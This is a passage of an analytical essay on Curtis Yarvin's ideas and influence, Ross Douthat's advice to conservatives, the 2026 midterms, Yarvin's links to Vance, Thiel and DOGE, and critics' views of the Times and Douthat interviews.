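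He doesn't expect to convert Yarvin, who he thinks would be satisfied only if someone restored the Stuart kings. He is writing for conservatives who are not monarchists but like Yarvin's zeal, and who suspect that talk of swing voters is an excuse for letting liberals win slowly. He advises them that a real revolution should aim for at least three presidential terms in a row. Parties have managed this three times in the past century: the Republicans from 1921 and 1981, and the Democrats from 1933.

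Douthat thinks the third term matters for several reasons. It almost guarantees a party lasting influence over the Supreme Court. The opposition can no longer blame its defeats on one charismatic leader, so it has to adapt, as Bill Clinton did after twelve years of Republican presidents. By then, many younger voters and officials barely remember how things were before and take the changes for granted. Woodrow Wilson, Lyndon Johnson and Barack Obama all had large ambitions, and in Douthat's view each fell short partly because his party lost the next election.

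He then turns to Yarvin's favourite president, Roosevelt, who acted boldly and sometimes abused his power. Roosevelt's changes lasted because he was extremely popular and kept winning. Even when he went after his enemies, Americans believed that he was mainly fighting the Depression. Trump has taken more power without persuading most people that he uses it for their good, so his actions are vulnerable, and his enlarged powers "could pass to a liberal president in four short years".

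Three cases are not many, and Douthat admits that the Depression undid the first of them. His rule also has exceptions, such as Medicare and the Voting Rights Act, which survived even though Johnson's party lost in 1968. Both had passed Congress with large majorities, so legislation may matter as much as the number of terms. Trump also looks weak on that measure. Levine, in *the weakness of Trump’s domestic strategy*, reports Yuval Levin's finding that Trump signed fewer laws in 2025 than any other modern president in the first year of a term.

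Douthat also assumes there will be a next election. Someone who wants to abolish elections could reply that a CEO-monarch would never have to hand power to a liberal. But if an attempt to abolish elections failed, the next president would inherit whatever powers the attempt had created, and that president might be a Democrat with good reason to use them.

A month earlier, in *Trump's imperial presidency may not end with him*, Douthat (2025) had considered which of Trump's powers were likely to outlast his presidency. He thought a Democratic president would gladly keep Trump's control over agencies and grants, which has some constitutional basis and partial approval from the Supreme Court. He also expected the power to wage small wars without Congress to last, and thought the future of the tariff power would depend mainly on the Court. He thought Trump's pressure on law firms and universities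 would be harder to copy because it relied on Trump's own shamelessness.

In his last Times column, in 2026, Douthat judged that a Democratic successor could easily roll back any policy legacy Trump left. This is compatible with his earlier column, because a successor can reverse a policy but keep the power used to make it. Taylor, who quotes the 2026 column in Outside the Beltway, thinks it dismisses a great deal of harm, including deaths caused by the dismantling of USAID, the foreign aid agency.

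### The 2026 midterms

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress. By 15 November they led 256 to 170 in the House, with nine races uncalled, and 55 to 44 in the Senate, according to *Two More Years of the MAGA Political Toolbox* (Martí, 2026). *The Trump Decade Is Over* (Thompson, 2026) put the expected margin in the national House vote at about 13 points. Democrats won a Senate seat in Texas by 12 points and another in Kansas, their first there since the Great Depression.

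The president's party usually loses ground between presidential elections, and it has gained House seats in only two midterms since the Second World War. Al-Gharbi (2025), in *many overinterpret 2025 elections*, had warned a year earlier against reading much into such swings. This defeat was much larger than usual, though, and it confirms that Trump had not built the majority Douthat wanted. Yarvin too had warned that losing Congress would put the administration on the defensive. Trump followed neither man's advice, so the result can't show that Douthat's would have worked, or how a CEO-monarch, who would not face midterms, would govern.

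Yarvin (2026) wrote the next day, in *The midterm postmortem*, that Republicans lost because they think voters care about issues. He describes America as a "Third World democracy in which parties are armies". He says these armies are driven by loathing and fear, and that the better organised one wins. In his account, the Democrats have an army, while the Republican Party is only a label, and each of its politicians raises his own money and makes his own deals. He expects the 2028 election to destroy one party or the other, and he argues that Trump should resign at once so that Vance can run as the sitting president.

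In his reply, Beauchamp asks what it means to call a party an army. Every election is a contest for power, so the comparison has to claim more than that, and he finds no evidence for a stronger claim. Yarvin writes that the Democratic radicals have "pretty much won", but House Democrats had just chosen the moderate Hakeem Jeffries as their candidate for Speaker by 251 votes to 11. Yarvin also calls Congress the chief executive of the executive branch, which Beauchamp thinks ignores thirty years of growing presidential power. He is equally critical of an August 2026 essay in which Yarvin contrasts "petty" politics, which follows regular procedure, with a "grand" politics in which "anything can happen".

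Beauchamp goes too far in concluding that there is no thought in Yarvin's writing. Yarvin's claim that Republicans are badly organised is clear enough to test, and it may be partly true. But his claim that Democrats in Congress have "absolute" voting discipline is false. In November 2025 eight members of the Senate Democratic caucus broke with most of their colleagues to end a government shutdown. Voters don't fit the theory well either. Mississippi had recently backed Trump by 23 points, and Thompson reported the day after the election that prediction markets gave the Democrat there a better than 90 percent chance of taking its Senate seat. Republicans staying at home could explain part of such a swing, but that would also count against the theory, since loyal soldiers don't usually stay at home.

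Yarvin has contempt for elections, but he now tells Republicans that winning the next one is the only thing that matters. After that, he sees two ways for a president to get real power. One is to have a Congress that passes whatever the White House writes, as he believes Roosevelt did. A president gets a Congress like that by being very popular, which was Douthat's advice. The other is to reinterpret the Constitution so that neither Congress nor the courts can overrule the executive. That would take less persuasion, but it would leave them unable to stop a bad president, and Yarvin no longer proposes a board of directors to do it instead.

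## How much influence Yarvin had, and whether the Times should have published the interview

Marchese interviewed Yarvin because powerful people had started listening to him. Plenty of evidence shows that such people read Yarvin, like him and borrow his vocabulary, but it is much harder to find anything they did because of him.

### Vance, Thiel, Andreessen and Anton

Vance comes closest. In *Curtis Yarvin helped inspire DOGE. Now he scorns it* (Washington Post, May 2025), Jamison and Dwoskin quote him saying on a right-wing podcast in 2021, "There's this guy, Curtis Yarvin, who's written about some of these things." Vance then said that if Trump won a second term, he should "fire every single mid-level bureaucrat", replace them with "our people" and defy any court that tried to stop him. Both Vance and Blake Masters, another protégé of Thiel's, cited RAGE in their 2022 Senate campaigns.

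Vance named Yarvin while recommending a policy similar to Yarvin's, but the policy had other sources. In October 2020 Trump had signed an order, known as Schedule F, that would have made tens of thousands of civil servants easier to dismiss. Vance also wanted to give the jobs to loyalists, whereas Yarvin wants to shut the agencies down.

Ian Ward, who covers the American right for Politico, thinks Vance mentions such writers partly to show the New Right that he belongs to it, and doubts that he gets concrete policies from them. The journalist Gil Duran argued with Ward about this on public radio in 2024 and reprints part of the exchange in The Nerd Reich's *J.D. Vance calls Curtis Yarvin a 'reactionary fascist'*. Duran replied that Project 2025 was a concrete plan. But the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, organised Project 2025, so the plan shows that other conservatives agreed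 with Yarvin about the bureaucracy but doesn't show that they got their views from him.

Yarvin and Vance don't seem close. Yarvin told Marchese that talk of their friendship was "definitely overstated". He told Ward that he had run into Vance once since the election, at a party, where Vance greeted him with the words in Duran's headline.

Thiel's venture capital firm invested $250,000 in Tlon, according to Yarvin. This is weak evidence of political influence, since Tlon made software and its other early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The private messages are better evidence. Kofman (2025), in *El complot neorreaccionario de Curtis Yarvin*, the Spanish translation of her New Yorker profile, describes a long confidential correspondence in which Thiel asked Yarvin for advice on handling the press. Yarvin also boasted in an email that he had been "coaching Thiel".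 But Thiel had announced in April 2009, before he met Yarvin, that he no longer thought freedom and democracy were compatible. He didn't need Yarvin's coaching to reach that view, though he may have been reading the blog by then.

Andreessen urges people he knows to read Yarvin, and he helped recruit staff for DOGE, the cost-cutting effort that Elon Musk led from January 2025. Yarvin told Marchese that he had been sending an article, the extract from Harold Ickes's diary about Roosevelt's Cabinet, to people involved in the presidential transition. When Marchese asked him to name one of them, Yarvin named Andreessen. The journalist Max Read asked in his newsletter that week, "This is your intellectual godfather?"

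Michael Anton, who became the State Department's director of policy planning, had Yarvin on his podcast and had lunch with him around the inauguration. Yarvin also had access to Darren Beattie, another State Department official, and in April 2025 gave him a plan for right-wing artists to take over the American pavilion at the Venice Biennale. The department chose the sculptor Alma Allen instead. Andrew Kloster is less well known, but his case is stronger evidence of Yarvin's influence. He became general counsel of the federal government's personnel office, where his job was to advise on dismissals. He repeated Yarvin's term and reasoning when he said, according to Kofman, that replacing civil servants could help Trump defeat "the Cathedral".

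### Yarvin and DOGE

The Post's reporting supports Yarvin's claim that his ideas spread mostly through young staff members. Two people who had advised DOGE told Jamison and Dwoskin that his writing had encouraged some of Musk's lieutenants to see budget cuts as part of a larger ideological project. One said he had given "the most crisp articulation" of what DOGE was trying to do. The Post also quotes "It's an open secret that everyone in policymaking roles has read Yarvin."

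"Everyone" is surely an exaggeration, and the advisers had a reason to prefer a grand theory to plain cost-cutting. They also said Yarvin was not advising DOGE directly and nobody had sat down at Mar-a-Lago and decided to put his ideas into practice. Still, they were describing their own colleagues and had no obvious reason to invent the connection. Yarvin probably helped some of the staff explain to themselves what they were doing.

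Yarvin's influence on their boss, Musk, is less clear. The Bulwark notes that Yarvin had not met Musk as of January 2025, and in May Yarvin told the Post that he still hadn't. Musk also had his own way of cutting staff. The email that offered federal workers months of pay if they resigned had the subject line "Fork in the Road", which he had used at Twitter in 2022 before cutting the company to a fraction of its size. Beauchamp now lists Musk among the people Yarvin influenced. The Times reported in July 2025 that Musk had consulted Yarvin about starting a third party, but Musk had already left DOGE by then.

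Yarvin gave the administration a C- in March 2025 and compared DOGE to an orchestra of chimpanzees trying to play Wagner. He may have been partly protecting his reputation from a failing project, but his criticism also fit his older writing. He had proposed RAGE to change the regime, not to save money, and in 2008 he imagined retiring civil servants on full pay. He thought the administration should have won over government scientists with larger grants and less paperwork, and that DOGE had needlessly made enemies of them.

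Danielle Allen, who had just debated him at Harvard, was not impressed by this. She told the Post that there was "no question" his work offered a blueprint for DOGE, and that the bad results came from faults in the theory. The historian Joshua Tait said that Yarvin "does own DOGE", but that it would probably have come about without him. Tait's two claims are compatible. Yarvin spent years telling people that the agencies deserved to be destroyed, and he can't disown the readers who believed him just because they acted clumsily. But if DOGE would have happened anyway, he is responsible for making that argument, not for bringing DOGE about.

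### Permission

Tait argues in The Bulwark that Yarvin gave the tech right few new ideas and instead gave it a "permission structure", a set of justifications that lets people change their views and behaviour. If the Cathedral exists, pronouns in an email signature are a step towards real domination, and a scientist who warns about the climate is only chasing funds. If the state has no business doing most of what it does, indiscriminate cuts are harmless. Someone who has spent years reading that America needs a king will more easily tolerate a president who acts like one.

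A State Department official partly supported this, telling Kofman that technology entrepreneurs don't care about the virtue, beauty or tradition that most conservatives appeal to. He said that for a long time Moldbug was the only person addressing them as a kind of right-wing progressive.

Read is more sceptical. He points out that conservatives have complained about bureaucracy, liberal culture and weak presidents for forty years, so almost anything Trump does can be made to look Yarvinite. He compares Yarvin to a baseball prospect who gets endless publicity and never makes the team. He also suspects that writers have the direction of influence backwards, since Thiel already wanted power and Yarvin supplied the excuse. Kofman took a middle position on The New Yorker's podcast, in *The Man Who Thinks Trump Should Be King* (2025), saying that Yarvin has great influence on the right but gets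 many of his ideas from talking to powerful people. That may be true of his recent ideas, but it can't be true of the Cathedral or RAGE, which he was writing about in 2008, before he knew Thiel.

The claim that Yarvin gave these men permission is hard to test, because nobody knows what they would have done without it. Andreessen gave Douthat a different explanation for his move to the right, blaming young employees from radical universities. That complaint resembles Yarvin's idea of the Cathedral, but an employer could easily arrive at it alone. Even so, Tait's account fits the evidence best, because it explains why people in power praise Yarvin and then ignore most of his instructions, which would be odd if he were their strategist.

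### Too weak to take seriously, or too dangerous to treat gently

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist who studies the market for political ideas, had avoided reading about Yarvin until the interview came out. In *Am I Supposed To Take Curtis Yarvin Seriously?*, published the same day, he wrote that almost everything Yarvin said was wrong. He compared the experience to listening to "a stoned, first-year MBA student" who half-remembers his father's history books. Yarvin had claimed that the executive branch really works for Congress. Drezner answered that Congress has spent half a century handing power to presidents, largely because it is the more dysfunctional of the two. On companies, he asked whether anyone wants the people responsible for the Bhopal disaster to run the government.

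Drezner wanted to know which of Yarvin's ideas Andreessen and Vance agree with, and why, and he cited the journalist Elizabeth Spiers, who made the same point. It is the right question, but it exposes a weakness in his own reply, which overlooks that people can know an argument is poor and still find it useful. He said that Yarvin's analogies collapse for anyone with a decent liberal arts education, but one of his readers pointed out that Vance studied political science and philosophy at Ohio State and did well enough to get into Yale Law School.

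Ben Werdmuller, a technologist and blogger, worried more about the effect on readers. In *‘The Interview’: Curtis Yarvin Says Democracy is Done*, he called the interview "far softer than it should have been" and complained about the lack of formal fact-checking. But he didn't want the Times to ignore Yarvin, and he thought even a cosy conversation left a reader convinced that Yarvin was evil.

Duran was complaining about Politico's interview, published twelve days after Marchese's, but he aimed the criticism at mainstream publications in general. He found it "mind-blowing" that they let Yarvin talk at length without examining how closely events in Washington were following his plans. In The Nerd Reich's *'Yarvin is the brain' behind DOGE, Washington Post reports* (2025), he complained that the big news organisations had missed Yarvin's connection to DOGE until May. He was right that it needed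 reporting, but an interviewer could hardly have established it on 18 January, because DOGE didn't start work until two days later.

UnHerd, a British opinion site, thought Yarvin had come out ahead. Its article of 19 January called the conversation a "masterclass" in disenchantment, or getting people to stop believing in something. Yarvin had told Marchese that people on the new right share "an absence of belief". According to UnHerd, Marchese helped Yarvin by responding with emotion, as when he said he couldn't believe he was arguing about the Civil War. The article cites Gaetano Mosca, an Italian theorist Yarvin likes to quote, who held that ruling elites justify their power with abstract principles. It treats Marchese's outbursts as an example of this, as slogans that show loyalty to an elite.

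Marchese sometimes expressed exasperation instead of making an argument, and a reader who already doubted him would have noticed. But he was right about the slave narratives, and being upset didn't change that. UnHerd doesn't check any of Yarvin's historical claims. Losing faith in elections also doesn't, by itself, give someone a reason to believe in a king.

### Critics on the right

Some of the harshest criticism came from outside the left. Cathy Young, a libertarian-leaning journalist and an opponent of Trump, wrote the essay "The Blogger Who Hates America". Astral Codex Ten quotes her description of Yarvin as a "trollish, ill-informed pseudo-intellectual". She also objects that he urges Trump to become more of a dictator while ignoring that dictators can go mad and do terrible things. Yarvin's admirers replied that his old design had a board to deal with that, but Trump has no such board.

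Kofman quotes a 2024 essay by Sohrab Ahmari, a Catholic conservative who has himself attacked liberalism for years. Ahmari says that a sophisticated Jewish city-dweller with an interest in eugenics won't join a torchlit march of people chanting about Jews, but will find the dissident right, the loose scene of writers and podcasters in which Yarvin is a senior figure. On this view, Yarvin's irony and learning matter because they make ugly ideas acceptable in company where they would otherwise be embarrassing.

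Ahmari helped found Compact, a magazine that publishes critics of liberalism from both right and left. In November 2025 it published *The Fantasy of the CEO Monarch*, in which Muzainy Shahiefisally argues that Yarvin misunderstands companies. A chief executive is not sovereign, because he serves at the pleasure of a board that shareholders elect every year. A state built this way would look much like a parliamentary democracy with unusually frequent elections. A rich man could also buy a majority of the shares, replace the directors and, under Delaware law, rewrite the company's constitution. In Britain, changing the constitution would take 75 percent of the votes. The new owner could then abolish the right to leave that subjects were counting on.

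If Yarvin answered that a new kind of state need not copy Delaware's rules, he could no longer use existing companies as proof that it would work. Apple, his favourite example, is a bad one for a monarchist anyway, because its board pushed out three chief executives between 1993 and 1997. The last of those dismissals made way for Steve Jobs.

### The same complaint about Douthat

Critics said much the same of Douthat when he interviewed Yarvin's publisher, Jonathan Keeperman, in May 2025. Phillips, writing in the online magazine Liberal Currents, accepts that what people like Keeperman think is now news, but objects that Douthat was too broad-minded to argue with him. Keeperman is best known for an essay on "the Longhouse", his name for a society ruled by feminine norms. He told Douthat that institutions perform worse than they used to partly because women have risen to lead them. Douthat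 then moved on to myth and Christianity and, according to Phillips, never returned to the subject.

Phillips does credit Douthat with telling listeners early on that Keeperman's associates included Yarvin and Thiel. But if Phillips's account is accurate, Douthat missed an obvious chance to question Keeperman's claim about cause and effect. He could have asked which institutions Keeperman meant, how he measured their decline and why he blamed women for it. Marchese was blunter with Yarvin, though he too sometimes let a claim go unchallenged because he didn't have the facts at hand.

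A year later the argument had widened to Douthat's whole programme. In *Don’t Believe the Ross Douthat Hype*, published in the left-wing magazine The Nation, Meyer (2026) counted the guests on more than 50 episodes and found that 83 percent were men and 83 percent were on the right. He accuses Douthat of giving good-faith interviews to people who argue in bad faith. In one of his examples, Jeremy Carl of the Claremont Institute said that "visual differences" make it harder for many immigrants to assimilate, and Douthat asked whether he meant clothes. Meyer thinks the question was credulous, but Douthat may have been trying to make Carl say "skin colour" aloud. Meyer doesn't report Carl's answer, which would help to settle it.

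His complaint about money is stronger. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, came on the programme soon after pleading guilty to defrauding people who had donated to build a border wall. Bannon talked about immigration, and Douthat didn't ask about the fraud. A listener deciding whether to trust Bannon on immigration would want to know about it.

Meyer also quotes a defence of the podcast from a Slate profile, which had praised it as "a communication line between us embattled liberals and the barbarians at the gates". But listeners can hear what the other side thinks without learning whether it is true.

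### What Marchese's questions drew out

Very few of these critics thought the Times should have ignored Yarvin. Steven Taylor, in Outside the Beltway, thought the interview worth attention because prominent conservatives were listening to Yarvin, and Werdmuller and Phillips accept much the same reasoning. Yarvin had gained his most important readers while most of the public had never heard of him, which complicates the usual worry that attention makes a man like him more powerful. Thiel was worried about attention too. In 2014 he asked Yarvin how dangerous it would be if people linked them, and reassured himself that their opponents wouldn't believe in a conspiracy even if they saw one.

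Marchese got useful answers from Yarvin, who confirmed under his own name that he still wanted the agencies gone and didn't believe in voting. Marchese also asked what steps people in power would take if they decided to "do the Curtis Yarvin thing". "It's not exactly time for that yet," Yarvin replied. After almost eighteen years of writing about this, he had no programme to offer the people about to take office. He added that he was an outsider and probably wouldn't attend the inauguration, though he did go to several of the parties. Read, who was sick of Yarvin, preferred the interview to most earlier coverage because it showed how modest Yarvin's influence looked up close.

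Yarvin was pleased as well. Kofman had lunch with him in Washington the day the interview appeared, while congratulatory messages arrived on his phone. He told her that he had mainly wanted to avoid damaging any of his relationships, and that he had also wanted to reach Times readers, who share his cultural background. He seems to have done both. The paper had given him some 4,000 words and what Drezner called "very flattering" photographs.

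The Times was right to interview Yarvin, but it should have heeded Werdmuller's point about fact-checking and corrected him on the same page. Nobody can check Roosevelt's inaugural address in the middle of a conversation, but the paper edited the conversations before printing them. It had time to look up a famous speech and add a sentence saying that Roosevelt made no such threat. Instead, the introduction gave a general warning, and readers who wanted the correction had to find Bouie's column four days later.

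Kofman's profile, published in June 2025, benefited from more time and reporting. She travelled with Yarvin, visited his house, and read his emails with Thiel. He told her that people in China can think and largely say what they like. When she looked doubtful, he conceded that anyone who organises against the government will have trouble, but likened the trouble to being cancelled. Duran called the profile "a disaster for Yarvin" in The Nerd Reich's *New Yorker shrinks Curtis Yarvin down to size*, and wrote that Yarvin had apparently tried to back out when it was too late. Werdmuller's *Curtis Yarvin’s Plot Against America* still argued that the profile gave him too much attention.
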